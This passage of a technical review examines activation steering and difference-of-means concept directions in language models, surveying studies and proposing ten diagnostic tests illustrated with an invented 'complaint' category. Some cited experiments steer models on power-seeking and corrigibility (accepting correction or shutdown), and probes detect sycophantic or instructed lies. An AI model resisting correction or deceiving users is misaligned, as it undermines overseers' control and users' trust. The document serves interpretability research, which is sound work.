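Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the comparison on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured how steeply the model's preference rose with steering strength. Across combinations of dataset and layer, directional agreement had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.82 with this slope, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio,

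$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-},$$

did about as well or slightly better, at 0.69 to 0.82. Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-$ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. Both relationships remained after statistical controls for dataset and for layer, so the original finding is not a peculiarity of Llama 2.

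Bhattarai and Alhanai investigated why these measures work by building artificial activations from one known concept direction and a varying mixture of other features. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. Since this artificial concept had only one direction, subtypes couldn't have caused the variation in agreement. The replication therefore confirms that agreement is useful for predicting success, but it doesn't favor mixed categories as the explanation.

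In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between the size of the average difference between positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour ($r=-0.045$). This seems to contradict the results above, possibly because they measured the raw size of the difference, without dividing by the spread or checking whether individual pairs agreed. The average difference can be large even when the individual differences point in scattered directions, if those differences are larger still. Bas and Novak also had another language model grade open-ended text, whereas the other two studies compared the scores of two fixed answers, so it is less clear whether agreement predicts success in open-ended text.

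### Several peaks in the shifts for corrigibility

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for groups among the shifts. Their method first converts activations to about 20 new coordinates with polynomial kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. The polynomial version also uses products of the original coordinates, so a straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in the original space.

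Curveball steering subtracts one class mean from the other in the new coordinates, moves the activation a fixed distance in that direction and converts the result back to the original space. It then adds back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the 20 coordinates can't represent. The method still uses a difference of means, but the resulting shift in the original space depends on where the activation started.

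The researchers compared this with ordinary linear steering in two small models. The table gives the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the target answer.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
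| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Results were mixed for open-ended text with a humorous, rude, excited or sad tone. In Llama, linear steering did better on three of the four tones, including rudeness, where it scored 85.7 against 26.1 on a 100-point scale.

Raval and colleagues then examined corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, in the Llama model. They divided the negative examples into clusters with k-means and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the overall vector and formed groups. The researchers also took a tiny Curveball step from each activation and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift and the overall direction. The distribution of similarities had more than one peak. They conclude that linear steering is a compromise between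 competing directions.

A mixed category would produce that result, but the analysis doesn't rule out other explanations. K-means will divide even a single round cloud. Vectors from different parts of the cloud will also differ if extreme negative examples have less extreme partners, as regression to the mean would predict. The shifts in the second analysis are the ones Curveball makes, which may not be the ones each input requires.

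The clusters could also reflect the answer letters. The corrigibility questions have options A and B in shuffled order, so one group of negative examples might end in A and the other in B. The letter components of their shifts would then point in opposite directions. Consistent with this explanation, the clusters were generally clearer for the four multiple-choice behaviours than for the four tones, which had no answer letters. Labelling the clusters by letter would show whether it is correct.

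Corrigibility in Llama is also the only one of the eight cases in the table where linear steering did better than Curveball. If competing directions were what made linear steering fail, Curveball should have had an advantage here. One reason it didn't may be that its shifts tended to be smaller for examples farther from their partners (a rank correlation of −0.42), whereas for the other three behaviours they tended to be larger for those examples.

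Curveball's success elsewhere doesn't show that categories are mixed either. In a test with artificial data, each class was a single patch on a curved surface, with no subtypes, and Curveball's advantage over linear steering still grew with the curvature.

### What one averaged vector contains

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split an averaged vector into component directions. They used answers to biomedical questions as positive examples and responses to general instructions as negative ones. From each positive token's activation, they subtracted the most similar negative activation in its batch, to cancel what the two had in common. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each difference by adding together, on average, about four of 16 available directions.

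They interpreted each direction by steering the model with it and asking another language model to describe how the responses had changed. In a final round of filtering, they removed directions that were irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant. In Qwen2.5 7B, four directions remained at the later of the two layers they tested. One introduced terms from cell signalling and gene regulation, another medical treatments and procedures, a third references to research studies, and the last diseases and their complications.

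The ordinary difference of means had a less predictable effect. Depending on the instruction, it introduced the concept of mouse models, immune signalling, scientific studies or, in at least one case, increased fuel consumption from heavy traffic. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar the introduced concepts were across 128 instructions. For the difference of means, this similarity was between 0.14 and 0.21 across two layers in each of two models. For the separate directions, it averaged between 0.33 and 0.46.

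Some of this improvement comes from the filtering, which favours directions with consistent effects. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences also helped, though usually less. On a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe responses, the averaged vector was less consistent than the separate directions in three out of four settings. The exception was a setting in which the averaged vector happened to represent mostly one topic. On this dataset, the averaged vector also contained a component that worked against the behaviour it was supposed to cause, and this cancellation may be why the vector often had little effect.

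These results are good evidence that one averaged vector can combine several components with distinguishable effects. They are weaker evidence that the category has subtypes, because a single medical answer can describe a disease, its treatment and a study of both. If most answers contain all these components, "medical" is a bundle of features that occur together, and its members may still form one group. If some answers contain only cell biology and others only treatments, the category has subtypes. The autoencoder uses several directions to represent a typical difference, so it can represent either arrangement. Counting which components occur together in each answer would show which arrangement is correct.

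*Capsule Lens* (2026) has clearer examples of separate groups. It applies k-means to the activations of concepts that show several peaks, and steers Qwen2.5 1.5B towards one peak or another. For words with several meanings, steering towards a peak changed the generated text to the corresponding meaning. But as with "bank", these may be separate categories that share a word, which is the easiest kind of mixture to notice and fix.

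### Other causes of unreliable steering

Curved representations can produce much the same symptoms as subtypes. On the weekday circle, the shift from one day to the next changes direction at every step, although the days form a single ordered sequence. These shifts would have low directional agreement, and clustering would divide them into apparent groups. A concept can also be present in a form that no single direction captures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts can be separated linearly in a model's output space, and this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Steering with a difference of means failed for concepts that a layer encoded only nonlinearly. Exclusive or is only one of many such encodings, so this finding doesn't distinguish a mixed category from a curved one.

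The steering strength may also be wrong. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the behaviour became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then less so, while the text became less coherent throughout. The best strength differed between kinds of behaviour. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strengths had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always changed the scores of the answers but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. The calculation for orthogonal subtypes predicts this pattern, since raising the strength increases the useful and useless shifts in the same proportion, but any badly aimed vector would also produce it.

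Steering at a different layer might help with some of these inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer varies between inputs and proposes predicting it from the input's activation. An analyst who tests only one layer could mistake this variation for a difference between subtypes. Some behaviours may also depend on knowledge that shifting the activations can't supply. Bas and Novak found that Llama 3.1 8B expressed personality traits about as well when steered as when prompted (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but was much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

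Finally, some of the training pairs may be bad. Random errors average out, but pairs that consistently represent something else shift the average. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested this by replacing some of the pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another, which changed the direction and length of the vector. If 30% of the pairs come from a behaviour whose shift is equally long and at right angles to the intended one, the average is 24% shorter and points 23 degrees away from the intended direction. A category with a 70% and a 30% subtype can have the same geometry, so you can't tell from the activations whether the minority belongs in the category.

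*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gives some indication of how often such a minority matters. The study compared the directions produced by five pairs of contrasting instructions for each concept. When some directions disagreed, it kept only the largest group with mutual cosine similarities above 0.7. A small pilot test selected this filtering for 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept. At the same layer and strength, the filtered vector beat the ordinary average in 67% of comparisons and produced more coherent text. The pilot gave no reason to replace the ordinary average for the other 54 combinations. But five instruction pairs probably don't cover all of a concept's subtypes, so the true share of mixed concepts could be higher.

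## Tests to run before trusting a centroid

The activations alone can show whether a category's members form one compact group. An analyst usually also needs labels for subtypes and contexts to find out whether one direction suits all the members. The ten tests below start with those that take the least effort and end with those that need labels. Several can pass when they should fail, and an invented example shows where.

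### An invented category

Suppose an analyst wants to find a direction for "complaint" and has collected 400 complaints and 400 other messages. Half of each set comes from restaurant reviews and half from chats between friends. 80% of the complaints are direct ("The soup was cold") and the rest are sarcastic ("Lovely, cold soup again"). The surrounding text in a review makes sarcasm easy to recognise, but a chat message has little text around it, so the network's activation for a sarcastic chat message resembles its activation for praise.

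The activations vary in 400 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The group centres differ in only three of them:

| Group | Number | Dissatisfaction | Sarcasm | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct complaints, reviews | 160 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Direct complaints, chats | 160 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Sarcastic complaints, reviews | 40 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Sarcastic complaints, chats | 40 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
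| Other messages, reviews | 200 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Other messages, chats | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The complaints' centroid is (3.2, 0.8, 0) and the other messages' centroid is at the origin, so the difference of means $\delta$ is also (3.2, 0.8, 0). Used as a detector, $\delta$ has an AUC of 0.92, but its AUC for sarcastic chat messages is only 0.25, so it usually ranks them below ordinary messages. A good set of tests should reveal this failure.

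### 1. Read the nearest and farthest members

One test is to sort the members by their distance from the centroid and read the twenty nearest and the twenty farthest. This takes a few minutes and can reveal wrong labels, a word with two meanings, or a subtype that lies mostly at the edge. In the example, about 12 of the 20 farthest complaints would be sarcastic, compared with about one of the 20 nearest.

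This may indicate a problem, but even categories that an average represents well have unusual members. A reader of the lists can also miss a gap between two equally large groups, because both are equally far from the centroid. Here, the lists don't show that reviews and chats form separate groups.

Using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the covariance of the data, doesn't help when examples are scarce. Pires and Branco (2019) proved in *High dimensionality* that with $n$ examples and at least $n-1$ dimensions, every example has the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean, $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, so a ranking by distance would consist entirely of ties. The only exceptions are degenerate data, such as data with exact duplicates.

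### 2. Compare the centroid with the medoid

The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. With squared distances, it is the member nearest the centroid. Unlike the centroid, it is always a real example, so an analyst can read it. An analyst can also substitute it for the centroid in an experiment. If the network produces sensible output from the medoid's activation but not from the centroid, averaging has probably removed something that later layers use.

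The distance between the centroid and the medoid can reveal a gap around the centroid when the activations vary in only a few dimensions. On the weekday circle, the medoid is one of the days, and it is farther from the centroid than from its neighbouring days. In many dimensions, this distance is large even for a single round cloud, so an analyst without a baseline will get false alarms. For a baseline, Pires and Branco recommend generating artificial data with the same means and variances and analysing them in the same way.

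In the complaint example, the medoid would be a direct complaint that lies about 18 units from the centroid. In artificial data drawn from one Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the medoid would also lie about 18 units from the centroid. The category therefore passes the test, even though it has two contexts and two subtypes.

### Why the data must be split

The next tests involve searching for structure, and with enough dimensions there is always some to find. Pires and Branco also proved that when $n$ points lie in at least $n-1$ dimensions, some two-dimensional projection of them will match almost any arrangement the analyst chooses. They took 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, and found a projection in which the points formed an arrangement they had picked in advance.

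It doesn't take an elaborate search to produce two groups. Suppose $n$ activations are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, and someone divides them into two halves by tossing a coin. Each half has a mean with a variance of $2/n$ in every dimension, so the squared distance between the two means is about $4d/n$. If the analyst projects the same activations onto the line between the means, the halves appear to be

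$$2\sqrt{d/n}$$

standard deviations apart. For 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 9. On new data the difference would disappear, because the division was meaningless.

(Some other shapes are harder to find. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) points out that a projection of pure noise with a given shape may exist even when finding it is computationally hard.)

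The solution is to choose the clusters or the direction on one part of the data and test them on the rest. Paraphrases of a sentence should stay in the same part, as should passages from one document, because otherwise the test data aren't really new.

### 3. Compare one cluster with several

One test is to fit a model with one cluster and a model with several to half of the activations, then compare the probabilities they assign to the other half (the held-out likelihood). Extra clusters always improve the fit to the first half, but they improve the held-out likelihood only if they describe a pattern that recurs in the second half.

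A simplified case shows when this works. Assume round clusters with a known standard deviation of 1 and little overlap. Let $D$ be the distance between two clusters, $p$ the share of the smaller one and $n$ the number of activations used for fitting. Splitting one cluster into two reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by $p(1-p)D^2$. But the analyst has to estimate a second centre in $d$ dimensions, and the model also has to allow for uncertainty about which cluster a new activation belongs to. Two clusters win if

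$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)D^2 \;>\; \frac{d}{2n} + H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Small subtypes are therefore hard to detect, especially with few examples.

On all the complaints together, the test supports a split by context, with 4.6 on the left and 1.7 on the right. The contexts are real groups, but they aren't the subtypes the analyst is looking for, so the analyst should run the test again within each context. In chats, the test supports splitting off the sarcastic messages, with 4.2 on the left and 2.5 on the right. In reviews, where the subtypes are closer together, it supports a single cluster, with 1.6 on the left and 2.5 on the right, and so misses the sarcastic subtype.

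A test that assumes round clusters can falsely detect two clusters in one elongated cloud, because two round clusters may fit the cloud better than one. Heavy tails can also cause false alarms. In simulations in *Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023), a widely used significance test for clusters that assumes Gaussian data often detected more than one cluster in heavy-tailed data that had only one.

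Clusters of real activations need more flexible shapes, but there are rarely enough examples to estimate a full covariance matrix. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters, each with ten main directions of variation plus independent noise, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Broad concepts such as emotions typically spanned several neighbouring clusters, so finding more than one cluster isn't necessarily a reason to reject an average. Many clusters, particularly in Gemma, contained a single word such as "National" in different contexts. An analyst should therefore read the members of each cluster before calling it a subtype.

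The silhouette score is a simpler alternative. For each member, let $a$ be its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and values near 1 indicate clear clusters. It can't evaluate a single cluster, because there is no $b$. Like all plain distance checks, it also works poorly in high dimensions. The two contexts would score only about 0.02, although their centres are six standard deviations apart.

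### 4. Apply the dip test to a held-out projection

The dip test checks whether numbers on a line have more than one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined the dip of a distribution as its distance from the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$\operatorname{dip}(F)=\inf_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \sup_x|F(x)-G(x)|.$$

$F(x)$ is the share of values up to $x$, and $G$ ranges over all distributions with one peak. The dip is close to zero for a large sample from a single-peaked distribution, and it can't exceed 0.25. Researchers usually judge its significance by comparing it with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked case that is hardest to tell apart from two peaks. The test doesn't assume that the groups are Gaussian.

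Activations have thousands of coordinates, and testing each one requires a very strict threshold. The correction in *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) divides the permitted error rate by the number of examples times the number of dimensions. With 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, a 5% error rate becomes a threshold of about 0.000006% for each test.

Guo and Shah avoid this by testing one well-chosen direction. They split the data at random, divide one half into two clusters with k-means, and project the other half onto the line through the cluster centres. They then run the dip test on those projections. A single random split can give an unstable result, so they repeat the procedure and combine the results.

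In 111 kidney cancer samples, each described by the activity of 1,000 genes, the combined test clearly separated the three known subtypes and showed that each was relatively uniform. With single splits, two of the subtypes were hard to tell apart.

The dip test often misses real groups. In simulations in *Efficient unimodality test in clustering by signature testing* (2014), it detected two overlapping clusters in 3% of runs when they were 2 standard deviations apart, 21% at 2.5 and 94% at 3. It does worse with small samples. In *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the documentation of a software package, Maechler notes that the result usually isn't significant for two groups of 50 points whose centres are 3 standard deviations apart. The true dip there is only about 0.017, while the observed share of 100 points below a given value can have a standard error of 0.05.

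Small subtypes are even harder to detect, because a subtype with a share $q$ can't add more than $q/2$ to the dip. When the analyst splits the complaints into two halves of 200, the two contexts produce a dip of about 0.08, which the test easily detects. Within chats, even if k-means finds the sarcastic messages, the dip is about 0.03, too small to detect reliably with 100 held-out messages. Within reviews, the projected subtypes are only about 3 standard deviations apart, and at that distance a group with 20% of the members barely has its own peak. The dip test will therefore probably miss the sarcastic subtype, even though it detects the harmless difference between contexts.

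The dip test can also be used without a projection. Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016), in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, apply it to the distances between all pairs of points. This worked well in simulations with up to ten dimensions, but it ignored small numbers of outliers, so it could miss a rare subtype. It is also unlikely to work for the complaints. Two complaints from the same context are 28.5 units apart on average, and two from different contexts are 29.1 apart. Individual distances vary by about 1, so the two kinds of distance merge into one peak.

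### 5. Compute the separability and mixture indices

Some categories form a shape such as a circle rather than one or more clusters. Engels and colleagues used two indices to search for features that need more than one dimension, such as the weekday circle. Both indices apply to a low-dimensional projection $f$ of the activations, usually a plane.

The separability index measures whether the plane contains two unrelated features. It rotates the axes to make the two coordinates $a$ and $b$ as independent as possible and reports the information they still share:

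$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if knowing one coordinate doesn't help you predict the other. Latitude and longitude may be nearly independent, so an analyst could study them separately, but no rotation makes the coordinates of points on a circle independent.

The mixture index measures whether many inputs fall into a narrow band, which suggests that they don't use one of the dimensions:

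$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\Bigl(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Bigr).$$

Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A Gaussian cloud scores about 8%, and two tight groups of equal size approach 50% as they move apart. A high score suggests that the feature combines things that don't occur together, such as different breeds of dog.

A high mixture index suggests that a centroid may be averaging separate groups. A low mixture index combined with a high separability index suggests a shape such as a ring, whose middle may be empty. Engels and colleagues used both indices to rank 1,000 groups of directions from GPT-2. The circles for weekdays, months and years, which they had already found by eye, came 9th, 28th and 15th. They couldn't interpret many of the other high-scoring groups, so a high rank doesn't guarantee a meaningful shape. The indices also describe only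 the statistics of the activations, not how the network uses them.

The complaints have a mixture index of about 17% in the plane formed by dissatisfaction and context, because of the gap between contexts. Their separability index is at most about 0.12 bits, and Engels and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as probably separable. But treating dissatisfaction and context as independent would miss the problem with sarcastic chats, which affects only 10% of the complaints. Small samples can cause the opposite error, because Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information by counting points in a grid of 1,600 cells. With only 400 points, even independent coordinates would appear related.

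### 6. Run the centroid through a model of activations

A generative model trained on natural activations can estimate how an unusual point would have to change to look natural. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues trained diffusion models on one billion activations from Llama models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

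To correct a point $z$, they first rescale it using the mean and standard deviation of natural activations, then mix it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\varepsilon.$$

The model then removes the noise in 20 steps. At $t=0.5$, the value used for steering, enough of the original point remains to preserve its meaning, while the model replaces details that look unnatural. A larger $t$ lets the model change the point more.

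How far a point moves can mislead as a measure of how natural it is, because the noise destroys part of natural activations, so they move too. Suppose the activations form one round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With $t=0.5$, a perfect model would move a natural activation by about 49 units and the centroid by about 45, so the centroid would look more natural than the real members.

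It is more useful to repeat the procedure with different noise and see where the centroid ends up. If it moves to one subtype in some runs and another in others, and never stays in between, it probably lies in a gap. Real members should go through the same procedure for comparison.

The model has performed well in related tests. When Luo and colleagues replaced activations in Llama 8B with the model's reconstructions, the error in predicting text rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's. Using the model to correct steered activations made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. The gain held for directions from a sparse autoencoder, for three personas and for sentiment directions computed as a difference of means. Larger models gave better corrections.

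But Luo and colleagues haven't tested whether the model can identify unnatural activations; they suggest this as future work. The model also handles each token separately, so it can't detect whether an activation fits the surrounding text. Because it learns from all kinds of text, it may accept a point that is natural for text outside the category. For example, a point halfway between reviews and chats might be natural for an email.

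### 7. Compare directions across subtypes and contexts

If the analyst has subtype and context labels, the next step is to compute a separate difference of means for each combination of the two, always using non-members from the same context. The cosine similarities between these differences show whether the category has a common direction, and a negative value suggests that the direction reverses between two combinations.

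Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect this cosine to detection errors. Suppose a direction comes from red shapes and has to distinguish squares from circles among blue ones. If $u$ is the difference of means for the blue shapes, $\sigma$ their spread along the red direction and $\alpha$ the cosine between the two directions, the error rate is approximately

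$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that scores are roughly Gaussian and that the analyst moves the threshold to the midpoint of the blue classes. It therefore doesn't include errors from using an old threshold in a new context.

A direction computed from direct complaints has a cosine of 0.45 with the direction for sarcastic complaints in reviews and −0.45 with the direction for sarcastic complaints in chats. The formula gives error rates of 16% for reviews and 84% for chats, so this test reveals the flaw.

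Sampling error makes the measured cosines smaller, even when the true directions are identical. The average of $n$ activations with unit variance in each of 400 dimensions has a random error with a squared length of about $400/n$, so the effect is largest for small groups. The table compares the true cosines with typical measured values.

| Directions compared | True cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
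| Direct in reviews and direct in chats | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Direct and sarcastic in reviews | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Direct and sarcastic in chats | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Sarcastic in reviews and sarcastic in chats | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A cosine of 0.78 could easily be mistaken for a real difference between contexts. To check, the analyst can compute two directions for the same subtype and context from separate samples of the same size and measure their cosine. Directions from the same context also share their non-members, which adds the same error to both and raises their cosine. Using different non-members for each direction avoids this.

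A low cosine may also mean that a direction failed to capture the concept. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), classifiers for an object's orientation, trained on different categories of image, had cosines of at most 0.20, and they also recognised orientation poorly.

Directions can also differ mainly in dimensions where activations hardly vary, which has little effect on detection. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

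$$\cos_\Sigma(v,w)=\frac{v^\top\Sigma w}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}\,\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

If $w$ is Fisher's discriminant for the test data, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the numerator becomes $v\cdot\delta$. The weighted cosine is then the separation that $v$ achieves divided by the best separation any direction could achieve. In experiments on truthfulness, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well directions from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same advantage across eight conditions with different models, layers and concepts.

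### 8. Leave out a subtype

One test is to build the direction without one subtype, then measure how well it separates that subtype from non-members. Unlike a cosine, this measures detection directly, and it simulates a new kind of member appearing after the detector is in use.

Ying and colleagues ran this test on truthfulness in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of example: statements that were true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world or within a work of fiction, and ethical and unethical behaviour. Classifiers trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after an instruction to be dishonest, with AUCs of about 0.55. A classifier trained on the statements made after that instruction had an AUC of about 0.28 on the original five types, which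 is worse than chance.

The types had a direction in common despite these failures, because a classifier trained on all of them together worked well on every one. Leaving out a subtype tests whether the remaining examples are enough to find a common direction, so a failure may only mean that the training data needs to include that subtype.

In the complaint example, a direction built from direct complaints has an AUC on sarcastic ones of 0.92 in reviews and 0.08 in chats. The analyst has to report each context separately, because the overall AUC of 0.50 makes the two subtypes look unrelated. A common direction exists here too, with weights of 2 for dissatisfaction and 3 for sarcasm. It puts every group of complaints at least 2.2 standard deviations above the other messages.

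A subtype can also pass only because all the examples share something irrelevant that the non-members lack, such as their length or source. A direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. When Ying and colleagues steered the model, directions specific to one type of truth made it more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made it slightly worse. If the direction is for steering, the analyst should steer with it on the left-out subtype and measure the output.

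### 9. Swap the context

One test is to compute the direction in one context, use it in another, and check that its sign and size stay about the same. This can reveal reversals like those Lampinen and colleagues found over the course of a conversation. Neuroscientists run similar tests on brain activity, measuring the cosine between directions from two contexts (the parallelism score) and accuracy in the new context (cross-condition generalisation performance).

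The complaint detector passes this test when it should fail. The true cosine between the directions from reviews and chats, each computed from all the complaints in that context, is 0.998. The measured cosine would be about 0.72, which is what sampling error would produce even if the directions were identical. The direction from chats is 21% shorter, which hardly seems alarming. A direction from reviews has an AUC of 0.99 on reviews and 0.84 on chats, so it appears to work in both contexts, though a little less well in chats.

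Because 80% of the complaints are direct, they dominate both the directions and the AUC. The direction from reviews has an AUC of 0.997 for direct complaints in chats but 0.22 for sarcastic ones. The analyst therefore has to swap the context separately for each subtype. If Lampinen and colleagues had pooled general and topic-specific questions, they could have missed the reversals in their experiments.

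False alarms can occur if the new context also changes which members or non-members the dataset contains. Using the same items in both contexts, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their questions, avoids this. For steering, the analyst should also add the direction in both contexts and compare the effects.

A direction that passed its tests in one version of a model needs testing again after further training, which also counts as a change of context. Ying and colleagues trained classifiers on factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

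### 10. Compare the ranking with people's ratings or an ideal

An analyst who wants to use a centroid to describe a typical member should check whether members closer to the centroid are more typical. The analyst can ask people to rate how good an example each member is, separately for each context, and calculate the rank correlation between these ratings and closeness to the centroid. If the category has a stated goal, the analyst can use closeness to the ideal instead of ratings.

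Suppose people rate angrier complaints as better examples, and five direct complaints have dissatisfaction values of 2.3, 3.1, 4.0, 4.9 and 5.8. The centroid's value is 3.2. The ratings have a rank correlation of −0.7 with closeness to the centroid on this dimension and 1 with the dissatisfaction values themselves, a pattern similar to that for the diet foods.

If we measured distances in all 400 dimensions, the result would be mostly noise. Dissatisfaction changes the squared distances of these five complaints by at most about 7, but random variation in the other dimensions changes them by about 28. A correlation near zero could therefore come from irrelevant dimensions, even if the centroid represents the relevant ones well. Projecting onto a few directions chosen using other data reduces this problem. A strong correlation doesn't prove that the network uses typicality, because both the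 ratings and the activations may depend on something else, such as how common a word is.

### Which test for which failure

Analysts don't need to run all ten tests every time. Reading the class members is always worthwhile. A detector needs a separate score for each subtype in each context, and it makes sense to check directional agreement before steering. The table lists the easiest test for each failure and the use of the centroid that the failure mainly affects.

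| Failure | Cheapest test that finds it | Job at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, or a word with two meanings | Read the nearest and farthest members | Describe, detect, steer |
| The centroid lies between large, separate groups | Compare one cluster with several on held-out data | Describe, steer |
| The members form a ring or curve around the centroid | Plot the main directions, then compute the separability and mixture indices | Describe, steer |
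| The direction neglects a small subtype | Score each labelled subtype separately; without labels, read the farthest members | Detect |
| Subtypes need different directions | Compare the cosines between their directions | Steer, sometimes detect |
| The direction doesn't work for a new subtype | Leave out one known subtype at a time | Detect, steer |
| The direction reverses in another context | Swap the context separately for each subtype | Detect, steer |
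| The direction partly measures the context | Compare the pooled direction with those from each context | Detect, steer |
| The best members are extreme, not average | Compare the ranking with the ideal or with people's ratings | Describe |
| Steering produces unnatural activations | Read the steered output, then try correcting the activations with a generative model | Steer |

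## When one centroid is enough and what can replace it

A category that fails one of these tests may not need anything more complicated than an average. Every replacement requires estimating more quantities from the same examples, and in several direct comparisons the single centroid did as well or better.

### Correct and incorrect answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated how simple a detector of wrong answers can be. They paired each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They recorded the activation at the last token in 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They then projected the activations onto eight directions along which they vary with the correct/incorrect label, and compared classifiers in that space.

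In the nine models compared this way, checking which class centroid was closer worked about as well as a trained linear classifier, with AUCs within 0.02. Methods that can draw curved boundaries, such as nearest neighbours, did no better. The projection helped only a little, because the centroid method already reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91 in the full activation space.

Using more than one centroid per class made the detector worse. On Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.913 with one centroid per class, 0.886 with two and 0.897 with three, compared with 0.910 for a linear classifier. Cho and colleagues conclude that each class forms a single cluster.

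The test doesn't quite show that each class has one peak, and is better evidence that one centroid per class is enough for detection. Extra centroids help only if subtypes need different boundaries. Suppose answers about health and answers about law form two clusters, and the incorrect answers in both are shifted by the same vector. Each class then has two peaks, but one flat boundary still separates the classes, so extra centroids don't help. The test also covers only one model and one dataset, and the AUCs varied by about 0.04 between parts of the data, which is more than the differences in question.

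A mean also needs few examples. With 25 labelled answers, the centroids reached an AUC of 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90% of their score with all the data. On Qwen2-7B, the centroids and the linear classifier were nearly equal with up to 100 labels. With 400, the centroids scored 0.907 and the classifier 0.894.

All of this holds within one dataset. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it did worse than guessing, although a classifier trained on HaluEval was almost perfect. The two classifiers' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08. Training on several datasets and testing on one that was left out raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. Two centroids are therefore enough to separate correct from incorrect answers to one kind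 of question, but they may be useless for another kind.

### One steering vector at the right layer and strength

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* makes a similar case for steering with a single vector ("rank-1" steering). For each of 20 concepts in three models, the study searched for the best layer and strength and scored the steered text out of 100. Across concepts on Gemma 3 27B, the best single vector scored from 74 to 93, and the best layer ranged from 28 to 49.

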